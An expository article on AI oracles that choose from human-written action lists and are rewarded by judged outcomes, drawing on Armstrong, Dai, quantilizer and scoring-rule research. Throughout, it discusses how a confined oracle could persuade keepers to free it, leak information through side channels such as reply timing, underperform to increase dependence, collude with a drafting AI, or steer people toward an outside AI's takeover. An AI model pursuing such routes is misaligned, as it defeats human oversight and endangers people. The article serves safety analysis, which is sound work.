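# AI Oracles That Choose From a Human List of Actions and Are Rewarded by the Results

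## The proposal and its origins

An AI oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. It controls no machinery and has no internet connection. People read its answers and decide what to do. Researchers who worry about AI systems far more capable than people have long discussed oracles as a cautious way to get some use out of one.

A much more restrictive design allows the oracle only to name one action from a list written by people. They carry out that action, wait for the consequences, have a group of judges rate them, and reward the oracle according to the rating. The design is appealing because people often cannot tell in advance which of several plans will work, but can usually say afterwards whether the one they tried went well. They leave the forecasting to the oracle and do not have to define "good" for it in advance or follow its reasoning.

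Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, gave the clearest statement of the idea in 2019, in a few sentences posted to an online contest. Nobody appears to have run the whole procedure with a strong AI, so the case for and against it rests on argument and on experiments with individual parts of it.

### Why a confined AI can still do harm

The contest's organiser, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had been writing about oracles for years. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) described an oracle as a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only through text messages. He argued that confinement is not enough, because an oracle's answers influence whoever reads them. A capable oracle could persuade its keepers to release it, perhaps by promising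 to end disease or poverty. It could also give them a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so useful to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off.

Armstrong's evidence that an AI could escape confinement through argument alone was a game in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI. Other people played gatekeepers, who would earn $10 if they kept him in. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five games. Five games with $10 at stake are weak evidence of how guards would behave with real stakes. But Yudkowsky had only human intelligence, and Armstrong expected a real oracle to be much more persuasive.

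Even an oracle that is not hostile can cause trouble if its builders design it to give whichever answer is most likely to come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that such an oracle, if it has much freedom in how it words its answers, may well choose wording that makes them come true. Someone who asks about future dangers wants a warning that proves false because people act on it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that an oracle that takes account of its own effect on the world can score better by making the world more predictable, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which every human is dead or under the control of a malign superintelligence.

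Armstrong argued in 2013 that oracles were still worth pursuing because a box at least closes off the physical routes of escape, and because people can agree on what a safe oracle is. Groups with opposed values would want very different things from an AI that acts by itself, but they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also contains early versions of two precautions that the later designs depend on. The first is to restrict the output, for instance to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that a campaign of manipulation would take far longer. Armstrong acknowledged that an oracle with only three possible answers can still push human development in a particular direction. The second is to reset the oracle after each run, which prevents certain kinds of long-term plan.

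### Two restricted oracles

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke worked out two safer designs in a 2017 paper, which they revised in 2018. In *Oracle paper*, a post announcing that work, Armstrong described the problem in terms of cryptography. Alice wants useful answers from her oracle, but she also wants to stop it from passing key information to an eavesdropper, Eve, who stands for anyone or anything outside the box that would cooperate with the oracle.

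A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, a chance device triggers what the designers call an erasure, in which the answer stays hidden while people wait to see what happens and then score it against events. At all other times, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward, so it gains nothing from manipulative wording. The oracle gives its best prediction of what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. The drawback is that its users do see it, which may change what happens.

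That is awkward for decisions. A person who asks which project to fund means to act on the reply, and the low-bandwidth oracle allows for this. It must pick its answer from a short list fixed in advance. People read the answer and may act on it, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens in the real world afterwards. The short list provides protection by limiting how much information the answer can carry. A choice among *n* options conveys at most log₂ *n* bits (a bit being one yes-or-no distinction), so eight options allow three bits and a thousand allow about ten. Suppose Eve can help the oracle only once she knows a secret key of 128 random bits. A paragraph of free text could give her the whole key, but a three-bit answer would at best cut the possible keys from 2¹²⁸ to 2¹²⁵, which would hardly help her.

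A series of 43 three-bit answers could do the same if the oracle worked towards a distant payoff. Both designs are therefore episodic. Each episode consists of one question, one answer and one reward, after which the oracle is meant to have nothing more to gain or lose.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also tried a toy version in which the oracle's answer changes the outcome. A small neural network was given 14 companies, drawn at random from 26, and had to name the most profitable. In one version, companies earlier in the alphabet tended to earn more. In the other, naming a company raised its profit by 10 if its number was even and cut it by 10 if its number was odd, so the network had to allow for the effect of its own answer. It was less accurate in this second version, which is the more complicated task. A network of that size, naming imaginary companies, could not manipulate anyone, so the result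 has no bearing on whether a short list keeps people safe.

### From stocks to actions

The low-bandwidth oracle grew out of an idea that Armstrong posted in June 2016 under the name Confirmed Selective Oracle. "Selective" meant that the oracle had to choose among a small number of predetermined answers, and "confirmed" meant that people would later tell it how its answer had turned out. In his example, the oracle is given 1,000 stocks and picks the one it predicts will rise most in the coming year. A year later, its operators give it a single number, that stock's rank among the thousand. Its only objective is to make that number as small as possible, so nobody has to define truth or accuracy for it.

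Armstrong attached several warnings. Making a typed-in number small is a very unsafe goal for an AI that can reach the people who type it, so the oracle must be tightly isolated and may not even ask what a question means. Its operators must reset it perfectly between runs, and it must not share a lasting goal with its copies. If any answer on the list would lead to its release and a takeover of the world, it will choose that answer. The oracle may also be less accurate because people will hear its answer and trade on it, so it must pick the stock that will do best given that trading. Armstrong thought it might sometimes pick a top-ten stock when it could have picked the winner if nobody had heard the answer, and he was content with that.

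By July 2016 the idea, or a close variant of it, had become the "Verified Selective Agent", one of the designs in a draft that Armstrong (2016) circulated for comment in *Three Oracle designs*. According to the draft, this agent and the counterfactual design would survive a slightly imperfect implementation, but a third design, which confined the AI to a virtual world for a limited time, would not. Armstrong's paper with O'Rourke covered only the counterfactual and low-bandwidth designs.

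A low-bandwidth oracle is useless without a question, a list of answers and a way to score them. In mid-2019 Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions: $350 for the best one to put to each kind of oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that did not quite work. His examples included the stock-picking scheme again, now with a thousand companies. Another example, closer to a real decision, involved a million AI safety projects in search of money. People could ask the oracle which team to fund, fund a second team at random, and reward the oracle if after a year they judged its team to have done better. After reading some early entries, he also required entrants to say how long an episode would last and how they would calculate the outcome, because the oracle had to receive its reward by the end of the episode, even if that meant estimating it.

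Dai submitted several entries, covering both kinds of oracle. The one titled "Consequentialist" is for the low-bandwidth oracle (LBO). People list courses of action and ask the oracle to pick the one with the best consequences. They perform that action and, after some time, reward the oracle according to how good a group of judges subjectively considers the actual consequences. Dai added in brackets, "This kind of subsumes all my other LBO submissions".

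The entry does not specify the length of the list or the wait, the number of judges, or how their opinions become a reward. The proposal also differs from the stock-picking scheme, in which at the end of the year anyone can look up how all thousand stocks did, whichever one the oracle named. With actions, people see only the consequences of the one they took. If it goes well, they cannot easily tell whether the choice was clever, the year was lucky, or every option on the list was good. Armstrong's second, randomly chosen team is one way to distinguish these explanations.

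Dai's remark about the other entries is mostly accurate. The table lists them alongside another low-bandwidth entry, by a contestant called William_S, all as they appear in the *Contest* thread.

| Entry | What the list contains | What people do with the answer | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Crime 2 (Dai) | Map coordinates combined with places to look, such as a basement or a browser history | Search there, and search whoever is implicated more intrusively if they find enough evidence | How serious a crime they detect |
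| Bug Finder (Dai) | Locations in a program combined with types of bug | Have experts look there for that type of bug | How serious a bug they find |
| Evacuation! (Dai) | Sets of neighbourhoods that people could evacuate before a natural disaster | Evacuate the ones named | The actual costs and benefits of the evacuation |
| Overlooked Comment (Dai) | Existing comments on a web forum | Show the comment to judges among random others, without saying which is which | The gap between the judges' average score and the comment's actual score on the forum |
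| Plan Criticism (William_S) | Lines of thought about what might be wrong with a plan for building a safe AI | Pursue that line and a randomly chosen one for a set time | Whether people judge the oracle's line the more useful |

Naming a place to search amounts to naming an action, and the seriousness of what turns up is a crude measure of how worthwhile the action was. "Overlooked Comment" fits less well because its reward measures how badly the forum had underrated a comment, not whether reading it did any good. Other contestants proposed much the same arrangement but used a statistic instead of judges. One suggested asking which of several companies that run prisons would see the least reoffending, weighted by harm, among prisoners released over the next four years, with the reward given after eight years.

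"Consequentialist" did not win the low-bandwidth prize. On 17 June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong named joint winners: Dai, for the crime-finding idea, and William_S, for the idea of having the oracle criticise plans. He gave no reasons for preferring them. Both are special cases of the general scheme, in which the oracle tells people where to direct their effort and is rewarded only after they have done the work. They are also more concrete than "Consequentialist". Investigators can usually agree on whether they have found a serious crime, and people can fairly easily recognise a flaw that would have ruined a plan once somebody has pointed it out. The crime-finding idea was still ambitious, since Dai suggested that it could support a "minimally intrusive police state". "Consequentialist" is broader because it applies to any decision for which people can write down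 the options and later judge the result.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a foundation has eight project proposals and enough money for one. It will fund whichever project the oracle names, and a year later three judges will score the result from 0 to 100. Dai's proposal, which is only a few sentences long, would then have seven steps.

1. List. The staff write out the eight proposals and number them. They remove anything they would be unwilling to fund, since the oracle may name any item, and then they close the list.
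2. Choice. The oracle receives the proposals and whatever background the foundation chooses to supply. It returns one number from 1 to 8, with no reasons attached. Say it returns 5.
3. Action. The foundation funds project 5.
4. Wait. A year passes, during which nobody asks the oracle anything else.
5. Judgement. The three judges look at what came of project 5 and give it 64, 70 and 82.
6. Reward. The foundation turns the scores into a single number and gives it to the oracle. The simplest rule is the average, here 72, though other rules have advantages.
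7. Reset. The operators clear the oracle's memory of the episode. When next year's proposals arrive, it meets them as a fresh question.

An outcome reward is one that people set after the action, based on its results. Project 5 earns the oracle 72 because of how the year went, regardless of how promising the proposal looked when the oracle chose it. A dull-looking project that succeeds therefore earns the oracle a higher reward than an exciting one that fails.

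The last two steps conflict slightly if the oracle is a neural network that learns from its rewards. The network can learn from a score of 72 only if the score changes it, and that change carries over into the next episode. Armstrong's 2016 post had already allowed for resetting the oracle and running it on further questions of the same type to train it. The reset is best read as removing what the oracle remembers of earlier questions while keeping any skill it gained from them.

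### What the design takes for granted

The procedure's safety depends on two assumptions about the oracle. The first is that it pursues only the reward for the present episode. An oracle that also cared about next year's reward might name a mediocre project this year to make the foundation more dependent on its advice, and the judges would see a passable result and have no reason for suspicion. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, a reader asked Armstrong whether he was just assuming that the AI would behave well. He replied that people give the oracle its objective, so in theory they can limit that objective to the current episode, and they can train the oracle episode by episode if it needs training. In the contest thread, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger doubted that training would reliably produce an AI with such a limited aim.

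The other assumption is that the oracle can affect the world only through its answer. Three bits a year is a tight limit only if the oracle can send no other information. An oracle that could email a judge or alter the file that holds the scores would have much better ways to earn 100 than picking a good project. It could also send information in less obvious ways. For example, if it can choose whether to reply after four seconds or forty minutes, and somebody notices which, the delay conveys information beyond the number from 1 to 8.

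A commenter in the *Contest* thread raised an objection to "Consequentialist" that applies even to an oracle that satisfies both assumptions. Suppose a hostile AI is about to emerge elsewhere, and one action on the list would stop it. If the hostile AI wins, it can set the oracle's reward to the maximum. An oracle that cares only about this episode's reward, and acts only through its answer, would then steer people away from the action that saves them. This requires an outside AI that is close to taking over and has some reason to reward the oracle, as well as an oracle that can foresee all of it. The commenter considered it a milder form of a problem with oracles that write long answers, where a future AI could shape the text that people read. The danger is remote for a foundation with eight ordinary proposals. It is less remote for the decisions on which people would most want a superhuman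 adviser, because the action chosen could determine who is in a position to enter the score a year later.

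## The list of actions

Once the foundation's staff have written eight proposals and closed the list, the oracle can only choose one of them. However clever it is, it cannot improve proposal 5, merge it with proposal 2 or suggest a ninth.

An oracle's choice of one proposal from eight carries at most three bits of information, and less if people could have guessed the answer. Armstrong relied on the same limit in *Contest* when he imagined asking an oracle which of his friends would surprise him most in the coming fortnight. The oracle might influence what he counted as a "surprise", but he replied that with so few friends to name, it had only "three bits or so of optimisation power". A full ranking of eight proposals can carry about 15 bits, because there are 40,320 possible orders.

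### Short answers and safe actions

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two ways to draw up a list. People can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow every shorter message. They don't have to check these messages individually, because all of them are too short to persuade anyone. Alternatively, people can check each entry to make sure it couldn't lead to the oracle's escape.

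Keeping answers short provides most of the safety for an oracle that only makes predictions, since a bare "yes" is unlikely to persuade anyone to do anything. It helps much less when people act on the answer. An answer of "5" is no more persuasive, but the foundation will spend a year carrying out proposal 5, which may be forty pages long. A three-bit answer is enough to start a project that breeds a dangerous virus if somebody put that project on the list, so every listed action has to be safe to carry out.

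Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that escaping earns it more than anything else could. Armstrong had warned in 2016 that such an oracle will choose any entry that leads to its release, however short or long the list is. The safety argument therefore depends entirely on people having kept every such entry off the list, and they may not recognise one. For example, somebody might list "move our computing to a cheaper supplier" without realising that the supplier's security is poor and the oracle could escape.

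Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, because the oracle then determines the outcome more than it describes it. Action lists are designed to work this way. If the list has eight projects, the one the oracle names gets the money and the other seven do not. This is acceptable only if people could tolerate any entry on the list.

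### What gets past the screening

If each entry that passes a careful check by the staff still has a 0.1% chance of being disastrous, independently of the others, then the chance that a list of *N* entries contains at least one disastrous entry is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. That is about 0.8% for eight entries, 10% for 100, 63% for 1,000, and 95% for 3,000.

Oversights are probably not independent, because staff who know no biology will tend to miss all the dangerous biology proposals. This clustering means fewer lists contain a disaster, though the ones that do may contain several. With a 0.1% chance of each entry being bad, the chance that a list of *N* entries contains at least one bad one is between 0.1%, when the entries are always all good or all bad, and *N* times 0.1%, when no list ever contains two bad ones.

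A disastrous action on the list does harm only if the oracle picks it, and an oracle rewarded for good consequences normally wouldn't, because the judges would give it a low score. The dangerous entries are harmful actions that would still score highly, which the oracle is more likely to pick than a random draw would be. The harm might appear only after the judges have finished, or the action might give the oracle control of its own reward.

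*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a closely related problem in AI systems that generate many candidate answers, discard those that a safety model rejects, and return whichever of the rest another model scores highest. In a toy simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the check, 1% were unsafe but passed, and the check correctly rejected the remaining 60%. The unsafe candidates that passed were worth much less than the safe ones, but the scorer's estimates of them were five times as noisy. With a single candidate, 2.3% of the answers that passed were unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, the returned answer was unsafe 99.96% of the time, because the scorer had almost always greatly overrated at least one unsafe candidate. The unsafe share did not rise like this when the answer was chosen at random from the candidates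 that passed.

Their test with real language models gave a milder and more mixed result. For each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, they drew 256 responses from a small model. The share of highest-scored responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. When they ranked the same candidates with a different scoring model, the share fell to 6.8%. Whether a longer list makes things worse therefore depends on whether the scorer tends to overrate the unsafe options. The experiment covers only one part of the oracle design, since a model rather than a human wrote the options and the scorer rated them before there were any results.

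### At most N times a random pick

Whatever the oracle's motives, the expected harm from its choice is at most *N* times the expected harm from picking one of the list's *N* entries at random, with equal chances. The expected harm from a random pick is the average, (*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ)/*N*, where each *h* is the harm that would follow from carrying out one entry, counted as zero if there is none. The oracle causes people to carry out one entry, and the harm from that entry cannot exceed the sum of the harms from all the entries, which is *N* times the average. The same bound applies to the chance of a disaster.

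The bound holds even if the oracle knows which entry is disastrous and people do not, because the inequality is true in every possible state of the world. No one can tighten the bound without knowing something about the oracle, because if exactly one of eight entries is disastrous, the lottery picks it one time in eight and a malicious oracle picks it every time. If each entry has a 0.1% risk of disaster, the bound is 0.8% for eight entries and 100% for 1,000, so a list that long offers no protection.

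The guarantee assumes that all the harm comes from the action itself, and that people would carry out an action the same way whether the oracle or a lottery chose it. If the foundation would spend twice as much on a project because a superhuman adviser had chosen it, the oracle should be compared with a lottery whose winner also gets twice as much.

Counting bits can make a long list sound safer than it is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) quotes a theorem by Beirami and colleagues on picking the highest-scoring of *n* random candidates. By a standard measure, the pick differs from an ordinary random draw by at most log *n*. This bound is small even when *n* is large, but the paper adds that "a logarithm that grows slowly is not a constant". Ten bits are enough to make a rare event about a thousand times as likely. Each extra bit doubles the bound on harm, a trade-off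 that one contestant in *Contest* also pointed out.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make powerful AI safe, based an AI design on similar arithmetic. Her "quantilizer" starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the main result. The expected harm from picking from the top 10% is at most 10 times the expected harm from drawing from the base distribution, because narrowing the pool to a tenth makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

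An oracle that picks the best of *N* listed entries is a quantilizer whose top fraction is 1/*N*, so the two bounds are the same. *when to use quantilization* explains why always taking the best action is unsafe when the range of actions is unlimited. The AI may choose something a person would almost never do, and the hidden harm from such an action has no limit. A finite list of human proposals limits the factor in the bound to *N*. A list also has the practical advantage that people control its length themselves, whereas they have to trust a quantilizer to randomise as designed.

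Both designs depend on the quality of the options they choose from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely to be safe, but then asks where a trusted heap would come from. If five of the foundation's eight proposals would do serious harm, the lottery is already dangerous, and a bound of eight times the lottery's risk guarantees nothing. *Embedded Agency* also describes the fraction as a knob that seems to improve performance as people turn it, but also raises the risk until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Lengthening the list can have the same effect. A foundation that did well with eight entries, then with fifty, might see no reason to stop before a thousand.

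### What a longer list buys

The best entry on a list improves as the list gets longer, but slowly. If the true values of people's proposals follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the oracle always finds the best one, the expected improvement can be calculated. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the best of *n* draws lies, on average, (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean. That is about 1.5 for 10 entries, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. If proposals average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, the foundation can expect about 75 points from the best of ten and 92 from the best of a thousand. Going from ten entries to a thousand roughly doubles the gain over an average proposal and multiplies the bound on harm by a hundred.

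The table compares the two, again with a 0.1% risk per entry. The last column is based on the pessimistic assumptions that the oracle picks a disastrous entry whenever there is one and that a disaster is 100 standard deviations below an average project.

| Entries | Bits | Best entry, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that the list contains a disaster | Expected value in the worst case, in standard deviations |
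|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | −0.1 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.8% | +0.6 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.0% | +0.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 9.5% | −7.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 63% | −62 |

On these assumptions, the best list has about six entries. Milder disasters would justify a longer one. If a disaster lay only five standard deviations below the average, 100 entries would be better than ten, though 1,000 would still be a bad idea. If the oracle reliably avoided disasters, a longer list would be better. The right length depends mostly on how much people distrust the oracle, which is hard to quantify. The figures for the benefit assume that the oracle always picks the best action on the list, and a real oracle would achieve only part of that benefit.

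*When to use quantilization* draws a similar distinction. Always taking the best-looking action may be the right policy if there is a limit to how bad any action can be. Choosing at random from a top fraction of the actions is most useful where an action can be much worse than it looks but not much better, and where the actions people ordinarily choose seldom cause such hidden harm.

A foundation with 1,000 proposals can get some of the same protection by drawing ten by lot and showing the oracle only those. Each proposal then has at most a 1-in-100 chance of being funded, against 1 in 1,000 in a pure lottery, so the bound on harm falls from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10. The expected benefit falls to 1.5 standard deviations. A true quantilizer choosing at random from the top 100 would average about 1.75 with the same bound. But the oracle would have to identify those 100 in an answer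 of about 464 bits, and people would have to let a machine draw the winner and delete the rest unread. The small gain hardly seems worth letting the oracle send that much information.

Assuming a normal distribution may also understate the value of long lists. If a few proposals are worth vastly more than the rest, the best entry improves much faster as the list grows. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a standard model of such lopsided values, the best entry's expected value grows with the square root of *N*, so a list a hundred times as long has a best entry about ten times as good. Values are even more lopsided in a search for a single hidden thing. If one line of code in a million contains a serious bug, ten lines chosen at random have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it, and each extra line adds one in a million to that chance.

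Whatever the distribution, the result cannot be better than the best proposal that somebody wrote. If nobody at the foundation thinks of the project that would have cured the disease, even a perfect oracle will not fund it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the same point about language models that pick the best of several drafts, since they can only return answers that the underlying model has already produced.

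### Lists too long to write out

Three of Dai's contest entries, "Pre-Crime 2", "Bug Finder" and "Evacuation!", partly get around this limit. In each, people supply a rule that generates the options instead of writing them out one by one, which produces enormous lists.

For "Bug Finder", Dai's example bug types are off-by-one errors, buffer overflows, insecure cryptography and "other". A program of a million lines therefore gives four million combinations of line and bug type, or about 22 bits. That is a long message for a low-bandwidth oracle, but the actions are nearly harmless, since an expert who checks a line of code can at worst waste some time. People could still do harm with the bugs they find, and Dai suggested using the scheme for cyberattack as well as defence. In the foundation example, the message is tiny but the actions could do real damage.

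A commenter suggested reducing the bandwidth by using existing software that estimates where faults are likely to be. If the software flagged 50 lines, the oracle would choose among 200 combinations, which takes fewer than eight bits. But the oracle could then no longer point to bugs that the software had overlooked, which are the ones people most need an oracle to find. People could instead give the likely locations short codes and the unlikely ones long codes. That lowers the average length of an answer but still allows long answers, and an oracle trying to send a message would use the long codes.

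Dai does not say how fine the map coordinates in "Pre-Crime 2" are. If they mark out ten-metre squares, the Earth's surface has about five trillion squares. With eight kinds of place to search in each, the list has some 40 trillion entries, and choosing one conveys about 45 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke used five bits as their example of a length at which people might be confident that any message is safe.

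What the searchers read may be a bigger problem than the number of bits. Map coordinates alone won't persuade anyone, but the searchers will read what they find, and a browser history can lead them to unchecked text of any length. An oracle that could gain by showing the police a particular document would only have to name a computer that holds it. The people who wrote the rule know what kind of action each entry is, but not what carrying it out will expose them to.

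The list grows fastest in "Evacuation!" because each answer is a set of neighbourhoods. Three neighbourhoods allow eight answers: none of them, any one, any two, or all three. In general, *n* neighbourhoods allow 2ⁿ answers, or *n* bits. In a city with 128 neighbourhoods, an answer could encode the whole secret key from the eavesdropper example. Nobody could check all the combinations, and they can do harm, because emptying a district closes its hospitals and leaves its laboratories and power stations unattended. City planners could instead write a dozen complete evacuation plans, check each one and let the oracle choose. Its answer would then carry fewer than four bits, but the chosen plan might not fit the actual flood well.

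### Who writes the entries

Dai gave a reason for having people write the options in another of his entries, on phishing. An oracle would predict how a target would respond to each candidate message, but people would write the candidates. They would avoid messages with bad side effects, such as psychological damage to the recipient or code that copies itself. A human-written list reflects many judgements like this that nobody has had to spell out. These judgements make a random entry fairly safe, and without that safety the *N*-times bound would have no value.

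Writing the list gives people a good deal of power. Someone who wants a particular project to win can list it beside seven hopeless ones. The oracle will then choose it because it is the best option listed, and the project will appear to have a superhuman adviser's endorsement. Letting several people with different interests add entries would make this harder, though it would also lengthen the list.

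Most lists should include a "do nothing" entry. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formal version of the list includes a blank answer, which stands for the oracle producing no output. Without such an entry, the foundation's oracle has to name the least bad of eight projects even if all eight would do harm. "Evacuation!" has one because the possible sets of neighbourhoods include the empty set. "Pre-Crime 2" and "Bug Finder" do not, so every answer sends somebody to look somewhere.

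The "do nothing" entry works only if the judges score inaction sensibly. If they give an idle year 0 out of 100 because it achieved nothing, but give a mildly harmful project 20 because the team tried, the oracle will prefer the harmful project. The staff also have to decide what "nothing" means, such as whether unspent money goes back into the endowment or into next year's grants. Doing nothing can also be disastrous, for example when a city is about to flood. If the staff leave the entry out but the oracle can fail to reply, not replying becomes a ninth option that nobody has planned for.

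An AI that helped to write the list could improve the best option on it by thinking of projects that no one at the foundation would, but it would also weaken most of the protections. People would read pages of the drafting AI's text, so the three-bit limit would apply only to the oracle's final choice. The *N*-times bound would still hold, but relative to a random pick from a list that an AI wrote, and nobody has much reason to think that such a pick is safe. If the drafting AI and the oracle were rewarded for the same outcome, one could write a harmful entry and the other could choose it, so answers that are harmless separately would be dangerous together. The theory of Wachi and colleagues covers only candidates that a system generates independently. They warn that repeatedly revising candidates based on earlier scores may make screening mistakes matter even more, though they did not test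 this.

Contestants proposed versions of both arrangements. One suggested that three counterfactual oracles each draft an international agreement, for instance to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that a low-bandwidth oracle then pick the one most likely to succeed. The oracle whose draft won would get a reward. Each drafter would gain by writing whatever the picker would choose, which might not be the best agreement. In another entry, people would write several screenplays meant to raise support for life-extension research, and the oracle would only rank them. Its author had earlier proposed that an oracle write the script, and accepted that human writers might make a less effective film in exchange for a lower risk of hidden subversive messages.

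A more cautious use of AI would let it only delete entries that people had written. The AI could then catch dangers that the staff had missed but could not introduce new ones. But if it could delete any number of entries, it could leave only one and so make the oracle's choice. The staff could prevent this by limiting it to one or two deletions, or by requiring it to give a reason for each that they can check themselves.

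## Turning the result into a reward

A year after funding project 5, the foundation has three judges' scores and must turn them into a reward for the oracle. It has to choose the formula before it asks the oracle its question, because the oracle will name whichever project gives it the highest average reward under that formula. Several reasonable-looking formulas lead the oracle to name the wrong project, even when the scores are accurate and arrive on time. Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem with human advisers.

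### Paying an adviser

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, the computer scientists Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a firm that consults a better-informed expert about a major decision. The expert recommends an action and predicts its result. The firm always follows the recommendation, sees the result, and pays the expert by a formula called a decision scoring rule. The firm never learns what the other actions would have led to, so the payment cannot depend on that. A rule is "proper" if no other strategy earns the expert more, on average, than recommending the best action for the firm and honestly predicting its result. A flat fee is proper but useless, because the expert earns just as much for bad advice.

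The simplest useful rule is to give the expert a share of the result. An expert who receives 1% of the value the firm obtains will recommend the action with the highest expected value.

Rewarding an expert for accurate predictions can lead to bad recommendations when the expert also picks the action. Brier's scoring rule, a standard way to reward forecasters, gives a score of twice the probability the forecaster assigned to what actually happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. An expert who has to forecast a given event scores highest on average by being honest. But an expert who also picks the action might have to choose between a project that is equally likely to end in failure or in any of three degrees of success, and one that is certain to fail. An honest forecast scores 2 × ¼ − 4 × (¼)² = ¼ for the first project and 2 × 1 − 1² = 1 for the second.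 The expert therefore recommends the project that is certain to fail, because its outcome can be predicted perfectly.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a proper rule can give the expert a positive reason to be honest about only two things: which action is best and how much value to expect from it. It cannot reward the expert for revealing how risky the action is, or how likely a particular outcome is. To see why, suppose a project certain to score 60 earned the expert more than a gamble that averages 60. A project certain to score 59.9 would then also earn more than the gamble, and the expert would recommend the worse project.

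Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that every proper rule pays the expert *f* × *y* + *g*, where *y* is the value the firm obtains and *f* is never negative. Both *f* and *g* may depend on the value the expert predicted, but not on which action the expert recommended. They interpret this as selling the expert shares in the project at a rising price. The expert buys until the next share costs as much as it is likely to pay out, and so reveals what a share is worth.

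One such rule rewards the expert with *m* × *y* − *m*²/2, where *m* is the score the expert predicts and *y* is the score the project gets. The rule works if expected scores are always positive. For a project with an expected score of 70, predicting 70 earns 2,450 on average, while predicting either 60 or 80 earns 2,400. Recommending a project with an expected score of 60 earns at most 1,800 on average, so the expert does best by naming the better project and predicting its score honestly.

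An oracle that only names an entry makes no prediction, so *f* and *g* are fixed numbers. The reward has to be *a* × score + *b*, where *a* is positive and both *a* and *b* are the same for every entry on the list. The plain average of the judges' scores, which gave the oracle 72 for project 5, meets this condition. The foundation could also ask for a predicted score, which would help it plan. If the oracle rounded its prediction to the nearest ten, it would have 88 possible answers instead of eight, and its message would grow from three bits to about six and a half.

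Using the same *b* for every entry means that the staff cannot subtract their own earlier estimate of a project from its final score. They might want to do this to reward the oracle for telling them something they did not know. A project that they expected to score 20 and that scored 50 would then earn 30, while one that they expected to score 75 and that scored 80 would earn only 5. The oracle would therefore look for the project that the staff had most underrated. Dai's "Overlooked Comment" entry does this on purpose.

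In theory any positive *a*, however small, is enough if the oracle already knows which action is best. But it may need computing time to find out. Suppose the operators deduct points for that time, and the best project is worth ten points more than the runner-up. An oracle that receives 1% of the score gains a tenth of a point by telling the two apart, so it will guess if the deduction is larger than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, look for payments that limit a client's losses when the client never learns what the experts spent to get their information.

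### Forecasts of every action

People might prefer to see a forecast for each of the eight projects and make the choice themselves. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to do this, called a decision market. Traders bet on what would follow from each action, the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast, and bets on the other actions are canceled.

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that this gives forecasters a reason to lie. In their example, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The forecaster's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, people take the better action, and its reward averages −0.69. If it claims that the better action succeeds only a fifth of the time, people take the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and its reward averages −0.56. They proved that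 no symmetric reward rule can prevent this when people consult a single forecaster and always take the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule is one that does not treat some outcomes as better than others.

Traders in a market can also profit by lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader knows that solar's chance is 1/3 and agrees with the market about wind. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast, as measured by Brier's rule.

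If this trader corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company chooses wind. The solar bets are void, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast has not improved. But if the trader also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, and the trader earns an average of 2/9 for improving the solar forecast. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of the 2/5 chance it would have had with wind.

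Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty a trader's best strategy for every forecast only if every action has some chance of being taken, because a trader loses nothing by lying about an action that will never be taken. The decision maker must also divide each score by the probability it gave the action it took. For example, the foundation could give the project with the best forecast a 93% chance of funding and each of the other seven a 1% chance. If it funded one of those seven, it would multiply the forecaster's score by 100. A 1% chance of a hundredfold score averages out to the ordinary score, so the forecaster does best by treating all eight forecasts as if each were certain to be scored.

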